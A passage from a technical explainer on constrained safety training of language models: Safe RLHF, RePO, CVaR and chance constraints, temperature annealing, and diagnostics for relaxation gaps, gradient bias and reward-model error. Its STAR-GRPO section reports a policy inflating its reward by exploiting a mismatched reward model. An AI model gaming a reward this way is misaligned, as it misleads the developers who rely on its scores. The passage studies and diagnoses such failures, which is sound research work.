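where η is a step size. If λ is 1, η is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. If the average is 2 below the limit, λ falls to about 0.92.

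Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that annotators labeled harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. The constraint was not the only cause, because the researchers also added adversarial prompts and new preference data before the second and third rounds. They also tried fixed penalties with seven weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, the extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights performed worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to Safe RLHF's final multiplier has the same optimum, so the method's advantage probably comes from finding a suitable weight and adjusting it during training.

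Later systems kept the average-cost limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images as input, uses the same multiplier update. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

Suppose 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −1 and the other 10 have a cost of +8. The average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero, although 10% of the responses are unsafe. Since the average is below the limit, the multiplier update slightly reduces the penalty. A stricter limit does not rule this out. With a limit of −3, 10% of responses can still have a cost of +8 if the rest average about −4.2. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues,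 2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

Limiting the violation rate would avoid the problem, but the count of violations changes in steps. Replacing each step with σ(C/τ) brings the problem back. At τ = 1, the sigmoids average 0.342, more than three times the true rate of 0.10. The table shows how this and other measures respond when the safe responses become safer, and when half of the unsafe responses become safe, each with a cost of −1.

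| Measure | Original | Safe responses move from −1 to −3 | Half the unsafe responses become safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Average cost | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.55 |
| Average sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.342 | 0.143 | 0.305 |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 8 | 8 | 3.5 |

Making safe responses safer improves both average cost and the sigmoid more than eliminating half the violations does. The last two measures improve only when violations decrease.

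The sigmoid is also nearly flat at the worst responses. At τ = 1, its slope is 0.197 at a cost of −1 and 0.0003 at +8, almost 600 times smaller. Lowering τ to 0.1 brings the average within 0.0001 of the true rate but leaves almost no slope at either cost. Raising τ to 8 gives the two groups similar slopes, but the sigmoid is then close to a straight line over this range, so its average behaves much like the average cost.

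These slopes do not matter for policy gradients, which never differentiate the cost. A developer using them can assign a cost of 1 to each violation and 0 to every other response, so the average cost is exactly the violation rate. However, this count ignores severity, and a batch without violations provides no information.

### The case for averages

No ordinary language model can satisfy the original rule exactly, because its softmax gives every possible response a nonzero probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also argues that enforcing a limit on each response would mean optimizing against the worst violation, which makes training brittle. An average cost has the same form as the average reward, so the same policy-gradient method can handle both.

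An average also uses information from every sample. If 0.1% of responses are unsafe, a batch of 64 contains no violations about 94% of the time, but the average cost of such a batch still shows whether responses are moving toward the limit or away from it. Confirming with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses with no violations, whereas a few hundred can be enough to estimate the average cost if costs do not vary much.

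This advantage shrinks when a few responses have extreme costs. In the 100-response example, the standard deviation is 2.7, so the standard error of the average is 0.27. That is too large to tell whether the true average is above or below zero.

### Whether the multiplier settles

A primal–dual method can also fail to reach its target. When the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. By the time the average is back within the limit, λ may be too high. λ then falls, the policy becomes less safe again, and the cycle repeats. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that standard methods guarantee convergence only for an average over all training steps. Developers deploy the last policy, which could be at any point in the cycle.

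Their optimistic method anticipates the next update. In the version they tested on a language model, the multiplier is updated using 2g_t − g_(t−1), where g_t is the multiplier's current gradient and g_(t−1) is the previous one. If the average cost was 0.5 above the limit and is now 0.3 above, the multiplier changes as if the cost were only 0.1 above, so it stops rising sooner.

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can set the probability of every response freely. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a region around the optimum, whose size depends on sampling and approximation errors. Both results assume that some policy satisfies the constraints by some margin.

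A policy can converge exactly to the constrained optimum and still give unsafe responses. In the paper's two-response test problem, the more rewarding response violates the safety requirement, but the constraint allows it up to 30% of the time. The optimal policy therefore gives that response 30% of the time. The optimistic method converges to this policy, while the standard method keeps oscillating.

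The researchers also trained Alpaca-7B with large step sizes, chosen to make standard training unstable. The optimistic method achieved better average reward and safety scores. Average scores do not show whether the violation rate also fell.

### Penalizing only the violations

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), by Peng and colleagues, replaces C with max(C, 0). A safe response then has a cost of zero, however safe it is, and can improve the objective only by being more helpful. The penalty weight grows in proportion to the average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed cap, and never falls.

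Peng and colleagues prove that without a cap, this is equivalent to forbidding every violation. With any finite weight, the KL penalty leaves unsafe responses some probability. The new average reflects severity as well as frequency, so 10 responses in 100 with a cost of +8 give the same average, 0.8, as 80 with a cost of +1.

One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Limiting the average did not make the model any safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. The next table gives the main results. GPT-4's rates come from a different set of prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the cost model's.

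| Starting model and method | Average cost | Unsafe, by the cost model | Unsafe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

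With Safe RLHF, Llama's average cost was far below zero, yet 23.3% of its responses were unsafe. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF and RePO had similar average costs, but RePO had fewer than half as many violations. RePO's average reward, which measures helpfulness, rose slightly on both models, while Safe RLHF's fell.

RePO's penalty weight never falls, whereas Safe RLHF's falls once the average cost is low enough. Comparing the two methods therefore tests this difference as well as rectification, though Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. Running Safe RLHF with a weight that cannot fall would separate the two effects.

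Rectification stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones only if it is applied before averaging. Pandit and colleagues apply it afterward, using the penalty λ · max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is now the limit itself and the costs C are a classifier's sigmoid outputs, between 0 and 1. With sigmoid costs as in the 100-response example and a limit of 0.2, the average starts at 0.342, so the penalty applies. Once the safe responses reach −3, the average is 0.143 and the penalty disappears, although 10% of responses are still unsafe.

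According to the paper's theorem, the average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. If rewards can be negative, λ must be twice as large, because the average rewards of two policies can differ by 2R_max. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ without calculating R_max, so they do not establish that the guarantee holds for the models they train. Human evaluators preferred their method's responses in about 60% of comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the method also uses a different cost model from Safe RLHF, so the penalty may not be the reason.

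### Limiting the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version for rewards, which maximizes the average over a chosen share of the lowest-scoring responses. For costs, the 5% CVaR is the average cost of the most harmful 5% of responses. If a positive cost means a response is unsafe, a 5% CVaR of zero or less guarantees that at most 5% of responses are unsafe, because otherwise all of the worst 5% would have positive costs. A model can keep unsafe responses under 5% and still have a positive CVaR, so a CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the violation rate.

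Training does not have to sort the responses to find the worst ones. For the worst share a, CVaR equals the minimum over t of

t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / a.

In the 100-response example with a = 20%, the minimum is at t = −1 and equals −1 + 0.9/0.2 = 3.5, the average of ten responses at +8 and ten at −1. CVaR therefore uses a rectified cost, as RePO does, but its cutoff changes with the distribution.

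In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested CVaR and several other ways of weighting costs. Their method, RAD, compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at matching percentiles and requires the weighted sum of the improvements to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three random seeds per version. The cost model rated 45% of responses unsafe before safety training, 7% after Safe RLHF and 3% with CVaR weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, so a developer choosing by average cost would have picked Safe RLHF, even though it had more than twice as many unsafe responses.

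Not every version of RAD helped. The violation rate was 8% with equal weights and 12% with all the weight near one percentile, and both rates varied widely between seeds. One reason may be that RAD adds up the improvements at percentiles where the trained model gets better but ignores the percentiles where it gets worse. Suppose the reference model has the costs in the 100-response example. With equal weights, lowering the cost of the 90 safe responses from −1 to −13 gives a total improvement of 10.8. That meets the experiments' target of 10, even if the unsafe responses become more harmful. CVaR weights largely prevent this because they count only the worst percentiles.

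The CVaR version also received a lower helpfulness score from the reward model than Safe RLHF did. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Of the four versions whose weights rise smoothly toward the worst percentiles, three beat Safe RLHF by more than the CVaR version did, and the fourth was about level with Safe RLHF. The best of the four was judged less harmful than Safe RLHF in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful in 20.7%, and its violation rate on the original test prompts was about 4%.

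### Limiting the share of violations

A chance constraint limits the share of cases that may violate a requirement. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies one to fine-tuning on new tasks, which can undo earlier safety training. It uses a fixed set of safe responses and counts a violation when fine-tuning lowers a response's log-probability by more than 0.1. The constraint allows violations for at most 5% of the responses.

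Methods that limit the violation rate can obtain a gradient by replacing the count of violations with a smooth or piecewise-linear function that never falls below it. A sigmoid can fall below it, because it gives a response just over the threshold a value of only about 0.5. If the threshold is 0, and 10% of responses have a cost of 0.1 while the rest have a cost of −5, the average sigmoid at τ = 1 is 0.059, although the true violation rate is 0.10. Entesari and Fazlyab use max(1 + z/τ, 0), where z is the amount by which a response's cost exceeds the threshold. If the average of this function is at most 5%, so is the violation rate. Its slope is the same for severe and slight violations, and zero for responses more than τ below the threshold.

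In the main experiments, the threshold and τ are both 0.1 (the paper writes 1/τ as β). The function then simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0), where Δ is the drop in log-probability. The chance constraint becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average of max(Δ, 0), the same kind of average that RePO penalizes. This limit keeps violations at or below 5%, but it is much stricter than necessary, because a drop of 0.01 on every response would exceed it even though no response would cross the 0.1 threshold.

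The method follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, and when that would break the limit, it makes the smallest correction that avoids this. The guarantee assumes exact gradients, but the experiments estimate them from batches of 10. The new task was classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. The table gives the share of responses to 700 test prompts that a classifier judged harmful.

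| Model | Original model | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint prevented the increase in harm rates that ordinary fine-tuning caused, but the rates are still far above 5%. The 5% limit applies to changes in the probability of fixed safe responses, not to what the model writes. It also preserves the reference model's existing behavior, and the initial safety training had made two of the three models more harmful.

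The benefit of limiting the share rather than the average is also uncertain. Two defenses without a chance constraint, AsFT and SafeLoRA, had similar harm rates on Qwen-3.5-9B, at 52.9% and 53.1%. The most direct test would be the same algorithm with a limit on average degradation, but the comparison doesn't include it.

### Testing the limit with high confidence

The average cost in a sample may be lower than the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which trains against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the average cost, then tests the finished model on separate prompts. If the upper confidence bound on the average cost exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model.

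With a failure tolerance of 10%, HC-RLHF has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is over the limit. This assumes that the sample average is approximately normal and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. HC-RLHF never returned such a model in 30 trials, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 9.5%, just below the promised 10%.

The guarantee covers the average cost but not the violation rate. Suppose a test of 4,000 responses finds the same proportions as the 100-response example, with an average cost of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.7. The upper bound at 90% confidence is

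−0.1 + 1.28 · 2.7/√4000 ≈ −0.045,

so the model passes a limit of zero with 10% of its responses unsafe. The models in the experiments did much better than this, with only about 1% to 3% of responses unsafe according to the cost model.

HC-RLHF is a Seldonian algorithm, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such algorithms also allow limits such as a harm probability of at most 5%. The same test works for the violation rate if each violation counts as 1 and every other response as 0. For the 4,000 responses above, the upper bound is 10.6%, so the model would fail a 5% limit. But the confidence level does not account for labeling errors. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified only about 85% of responses correctly as safe or unsafe. At that accuracy, a measured violation rate of 1% to 3% could be far from the true one.

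## Setting the temperature and checking the discrete objective

A developer should choose the temperature τ relative to the spread of the scores it divides, then judge the choice by the discrete objective. Most controlled tests of temperature were done outside alignment, on logic gate networks, program synthesis and decision trees. They show that a bad schedule can ruin a run, and that a small relaxation gap does not guarantee a good model. Six checks help determine whether a disappointing result comes from the relaxation, the gradient or the reward.

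### Matching τ to the scores

For a pair with a given score difference, the gradient of a sigmoid relaxation is largest when τ is about two-thirds of that difference. A reasonable starting value for τ is therefore about two-thirds of the typical difference, so near 2 if the median difference is 3.

If the scores spread apart during training, a fixed τ acts like a lower one. Logging the ratio of τ to the median score difference reveals this, and dividing the scores by their current spread prevents it.

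Gumbel-softmax adds noise of a fixed size to the log-probabilities, so it needs a different measure. The largest weight in each mixture shows how close the mixture is to a single token. With two equally likely tokens, this weight averages 0.75 at τ = 1 and about 0.97 at τ = 0.1. At the same τ, the mixture is further from a single token when more tokens are about equally likely.

### Fixed, annealed or learned

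A fixed τ is the easiest to interpret. Annealing starts with a high τ to keep gradients steady, then lowers it to shrink the relaxation gap. Gradient descent can also learn τ along with the other parameters.

The clearest evidence that the annealing schedule matters comes from program synthesis. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained a system to infer programs from examples of their inputs and outputs. The system writes each program in tokens whose meanings it learns, and uses Gumbel-softmax both to choose the tokens and to execute them. In one test, the programs shifted a list by a few places. The two temperatures started at 8.0 and 2.0, fell linearly to 0.5, and stayed there until step 100,000. Annealing over 1,000 steps gave an accuracy of 0.00, 5,000 steps gave 0.41, and every duration from 10,000 to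 100,000 steps gave 1.00, averaged over three seeds.

The 1,000-step run spent 99% of its training at τ = 0.5 and never recovered from its poor start. The experiment does not show whether the temperature must fall gradually, because keeping it high for 10,000 steps and then dropping it suddenly might also have worked.

The shape of the schedule can matter too. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) used Gumbel-softmax to learn which weights to remove from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Exponential annealing, which lowers the temperature fastest at the start, consistently beat linear annealing on both language modeling and average task accuracy.

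Annealing is not always the best choice. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trained soft decision trees, which blend their branches, and then converted them into ordinary trees, which follow one branch at each split.

| Temperature | Soft tree accuracy | Frozen tree accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
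| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Annealed from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |

The best frozen tree came from a fixed temperature of 1, although the paper concludes that annealing is necessary. Annealing almost eliminated the gap, but its frozen tree was 2.45 points less accurate. A schedule that ended at a higher temperature might have done better than either.

Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used straight-through Gumbel to train two networks to communicate about images in discrete symbols. Learning the temperature τ improved performance by an average of 0.8% over a fixed, hand-tuned value.

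A learned τ is riskier when the surrogate depends on τ. For example, lowering τ in a relaxed ranking loss can improve the surrogate without changing the order, just as spreading the scores apart can. Straight-through Gumbel avoids this problem because its forward pass does not depend on τ.

A fixed τ chosen by a short sweep is a sensible default for most runs. Annealing is worth trying if the soft objective improves much more than the hard one, or if low temperatures make training fail early.

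### A schedule that stopped early

GRADE, the film-review experiment described earlier, shows how a schedule can fail unnoticed. Nel planned to lower τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training lasted only 250, so τ fell to just about 1.82.

Nel plots reward against temperature and concludes that annealing helps, but that optimization dynamics matter more than the exact temperature. The plot supports neither claim. Temperature fell steadily during training, so any improvement from training alone would look like an improvement from lower τ. The values also differ by only about 9%. Separate runs at fixed temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 would have tested the effect.

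Defining the annealing period as a fraction of the run prevents this mistake. It also matters whether a step means a batch or a model update. GRADE processed one prompt at a time and updated the model after every 16 prompts, so its 250 updates covered 4,000 single-prompt batches. A 2,000-step schedule counted in batches would have finished halfway through the run. Developers should log τ at every update and record its value for the checkpoint they keep.

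### Logging soft and hard objectives together

The most basic check is to compute the surrogate and the discrete objective for the same model, on the same held-out data and with the same random noise. For ranked lists, the two are relaxed and exact NDCG. For token mixtures, they are the rewards of the mixtures and of sampled text. For a safety limit, they are the penalty and the violation rate. For DPO, they are the loss and the ranking accuracy of the policy's own probabilities, not of its implicit rewards.

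A growing difference between the two curves reveals a relaxation gap. When Havrylov and Titov trained their networks on mixtures of symbols and tested them on discrete ones, communication success fell by up to 20%.

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Removing the Discretization Gap in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, tracked soft and discrete accuracy in an image classifier built from logic gates such as AND and OR. During ordinary training, each unit outputs a weighted mixture of 16 possible gates. Afterward, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight. Adding Gumbel noise and a straight-through estimator, so that each unit used a single gate in every forward pass, reduced the gap between soft and discrete accuracy by 98% and made training 4.5 times faster. With this method, all the units had settled on a gate by the end of training, compared with just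 over half under ordinary training.

In an ablation, the noise alone narrowed the gap and changed the speed of training. Adding the straight-through estimator narrowed the gap further but slowed training slightly. A hard forward pass can also hurt accuracy. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), straight-through Gumbel settled too early on a poor choice of operations and stalled at 88.5% accuracy, while an annealed soft method reached 100%.

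The check needs held-out data because the soft and discrete versions can perform equally well on the training set and still differ on new data. In a smaller experiment by Yousefi and colleagues, ordinary logic-gate networks classified 100% of their training images correctly in both soft and discrete form. On test images, the soft version scored 52.04% and the discrete version 50.72%.

The check also needs the actual discrete model, because the gate with the largest weight may not behave like the mixture. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, A and B. A unit puts a weight of 0.4 on the gate that returns A, 0.3 on the one that returns B and 0.3 on OR. Its outputs for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which are closest to those of OR, but rounding selects the gate that returns A. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate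 Networks* (2026) notes more generally that standard rounding picks gates by their learned probability, not by their effect on the task.

The relaxed and discrete curves can match even when the gradients are biased, as they can be with straight-through estimators, or when the reward model scores both mixtures and real text inaccurately.

### Sweeping τ at fixed data

A sweep trains the same model on the same data at several temperatures and compares the discrete results. The table shows part of the sweep by Yousefi and colleagues. Its last column gives the number of training steps needed to come within 1% of the best accuracy at that temperature.

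| τ | Final accuracy | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.6% | 972,000 |
| 0.05 | 56.4% | 602,000 |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 440,000 |
| 1 | 57.5% | 918,000 |
| 2 | 48.0% | 1,342,000 |

Accuracy varied little for τ between 0.05 and 1, but training was about twice as fast at 0.25 as at 1. A short sweep would therefore favor 0.25, even if a longer run at 1 ended slightly higher. At τ = 2, soft and discrete accuracy were both poor but close together, so checking only the gap between them would have missed the bad setting.

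The researchers attribute the benefit of lower temperatures to a flatter loss surface. Their derivation uses a series in powers of 1/τ, which is reliable only when τ is large, so it does not explain the results at τ = 0.1 or below.

The learning rate needs retuning at each temperature, because τ also changes the size of the gradient. Gourevitch and colleagues, for example, chose the best of four learning rates for each setting of their estimator. In preference training, researchers should also report each run's KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise a sharper loss may look worse only because the policy moved less, as may have happened in the NDCG experiments.

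A developer can also check the temperature without further training by recomputing the surrogate for two saved checkpoints at a lower τ. If their order reverses, the surrogate at the training temperature may be ranking the wrong checkpoint higher.

A temperature sweep cannot remove reward-model error. It can also fail to reveal the bias of the plain straight-through estimator, which led to the same wrong answer at every temperature in the earlier two-outcome example.

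### Comparing gradients

A developer can test for gradient bias by freezing a checkpoint and comparing the surrogate gradient with a score-function estimate, which is noisy but unbiased. The usual measure is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) used a million score-function samples as its reference and found that the bias of the relaxed gradient grew with τ. But the score-function estimator needed almost 100 to 1,000 times as many samples to match the relaxed gradient's cosine similarity, so a biased gradient can be the better choice when batches are small.

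Noise also lowers the cosine, so a low value does not prove bias. If c is the cosine between the estimator's average gradient and the true one, a batch of B samples gives roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν measures the noise relative to the average gradient. With c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, the cosine is about 0.08 for 10 samples, 0.57 for 1,000 and 0.80 for 100,000. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), which compares PPO and GRPO, describes c as a ceiling that larger batches cannot raise. A cosine that levels off below 1 therefore indicates bias, while one that keeps rising indicates noise.

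In practice the reference gradient is noisy too. *When does training on downscaled images yield the same gradients?* (2026) corrects for this by computing each gradient twice from independent samples. Suppose the measured cosine is 0.30 between the surrogate and reference gradients, 0.90 between the two surrogate gradients, and 0.20 between the two reference gradients. The corrected cosine is 0.30/√(0.90 × 0.20), or about 0.71. The correction becomes unreliable when the cosine between repeated gradients of either type is close to zero.

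Havrylov and Titov used a perturbation test that needs no reference gradient. It moves the parameters u a small distance ε forward and backward along the estimated gradient δ, and measures the discrete loss J at both points:

[J(u + εδ) − J(u − εδ)] / (2ε) ≈ δ · ∇J(u).

A positive result means a small enough step against δ should lower the discrete loss. After 400 updates, it was positive more than 99% of the time.

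They suggest using the same random noise at both points to make the estimate steadier. But if ε is too small, almost every sampled token will be the same at both points. If a token's probability differs by 0.002, for example, only about 2 of 1,000 draws will change. The test also accepts any angle below 90 degrees, and the overall direction can be good even when updates at particular tokens are bad.

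Neither test detects reward-model error, because the surrogate and the reference use the same reward. Both need repeating when the reward model changes. As Gourevitch and colleagues note, two functions can agree on every discrete input and still have different gradients between those inputs.

### Rescaling the scores

One check is to multiply all the scores by a positive constant and recompute the loss. Their order stays the same, so any improvement in the loss comes from scale alone.

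Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 0.5 higher than the rejected one on nine of ten pairs, and 0.5 lower on the tenth. Its average logistic loss is 0.524 and its ranking accuracy is 90%. Multiplying every score by 4.4 lowers the loss to 0.325, but the model still ranks the tenth pair wrongly. So if the loss falls by this much in training while accuracy stays at 90%, the model might have learned nothing new about how to rank responses.

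To compare two checkpoints, a developer can multiply each one's scores by the constant that gives it the lowest held-out loss. Any remaining difference in loss is due to something other than scale. A better scale is still useful if the scores are used as probabilities of human preference, or if reinforcement learning uses their size.

With DPO, the check applies to the implicit rewards. Scaling these rewards can change the order of the policy's own probabilities, so ranking accuracy based on those probabilities needs a separate calculation.

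### Scoring the decoded text

A reward model can receive something different from what users read, even when every token is discrete. In an extreme case, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, trained a Llama model against a reward model based on Qwen3, which has a different vocabulary. They passed Llama's token numbers to the reward model without converting them to text, so it read different tokens from the ones Llama had written. The reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6, above a reference answer's score of 8.9, and responses reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235.

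To catch this, a developer decodes each response into text, applies the reward model's usual formatting, retokenizes the text with the reward model's tokenizer, and scores it again. This is worth doing even when the vocabularies match, because the tokenizer may split the text into different tokens from those the policy generated. Tian and colleagues did not record decoded-text scores for the faulty run, so they do not show how large the difference became.

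STAR-GRPO trains on the decoded-text score and gives less weight to responses that score suspiciously higher through the direct route. It raised the decoded-text score by 1.78. A control that ran GRPO on the decoded-text score alone raised it by 3.24, with much shorter responses. The comparison is not exact because the control averaged its loss over tokens differently, but it suggests that scoring the decoded text is enough to fix this problem.

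The check misses cases where the reward model overrates the text itself. Tian and colleagues prove that no test based only on the difference between the two scores can detect an error that raises both equally.

### Using a judge that played no part in training

A second experiment by Tian and colleagues shows why an independent judge is needed. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to score responses against a list of criteria. STAR-GRPO also used a Gemini model to decide how much to trust each score. A Claude model judged the results but had no role in training.

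| Method | Training judge | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.564 | 0.271 |
| STAR-GRPO | 0.549 | 0.317 |

The training judge scored GRPO higher, and the independent judge scored STAR-GRPO higher. A reversed ranking like this is more informative about reward-model error than a gap between the two judges' scores, which is not itself evidence of error because one judge may be stricter. A training score that keeps rising after the independent score has stalled is also more informative than such a gap.

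An independent judge can share the training judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers, so people should also read a sample of responses. Any of the three errors can lead to bad text, so a low score from the independent judge doesn't identify the cause by itself. If the training reward is high on the same decoded text, the low score suggests reward-model error.

### From symptom to cause

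| Symptom | Most likely error | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The soft objective improves, but the hard one stays flat on the same data | Relaxation gap | Rescale the scores, then try a lower τ |
| Rescaling alone explains the fall in loss | Relaxation gap | Choose checkpoints by the hard objective |
| Two checkpoints swap places when τ is lower | Relaxation gap | Compare their hard scores directly |
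| Reward on real samples stalls, but a policy gradient can still raise it | Gradient bias | Run the cosine or perturbation test |
| The gradient cosine levels off below 1 as batches grow | Gradient bias | Lower τ or change the estimator |
| The gradient cosine is low but rises with batch size | None of the three; the cause is noise | Use larger batches or raise τ |
| Reward is high on the policy's raw tokens but low on decoded text | Reward-model error, caused by the input format | Train on the decoded-text score |
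| Reward rises on decoded text, but an independent judge's score does not | Reward-model error | Read the top-scoring responses and relabel them |
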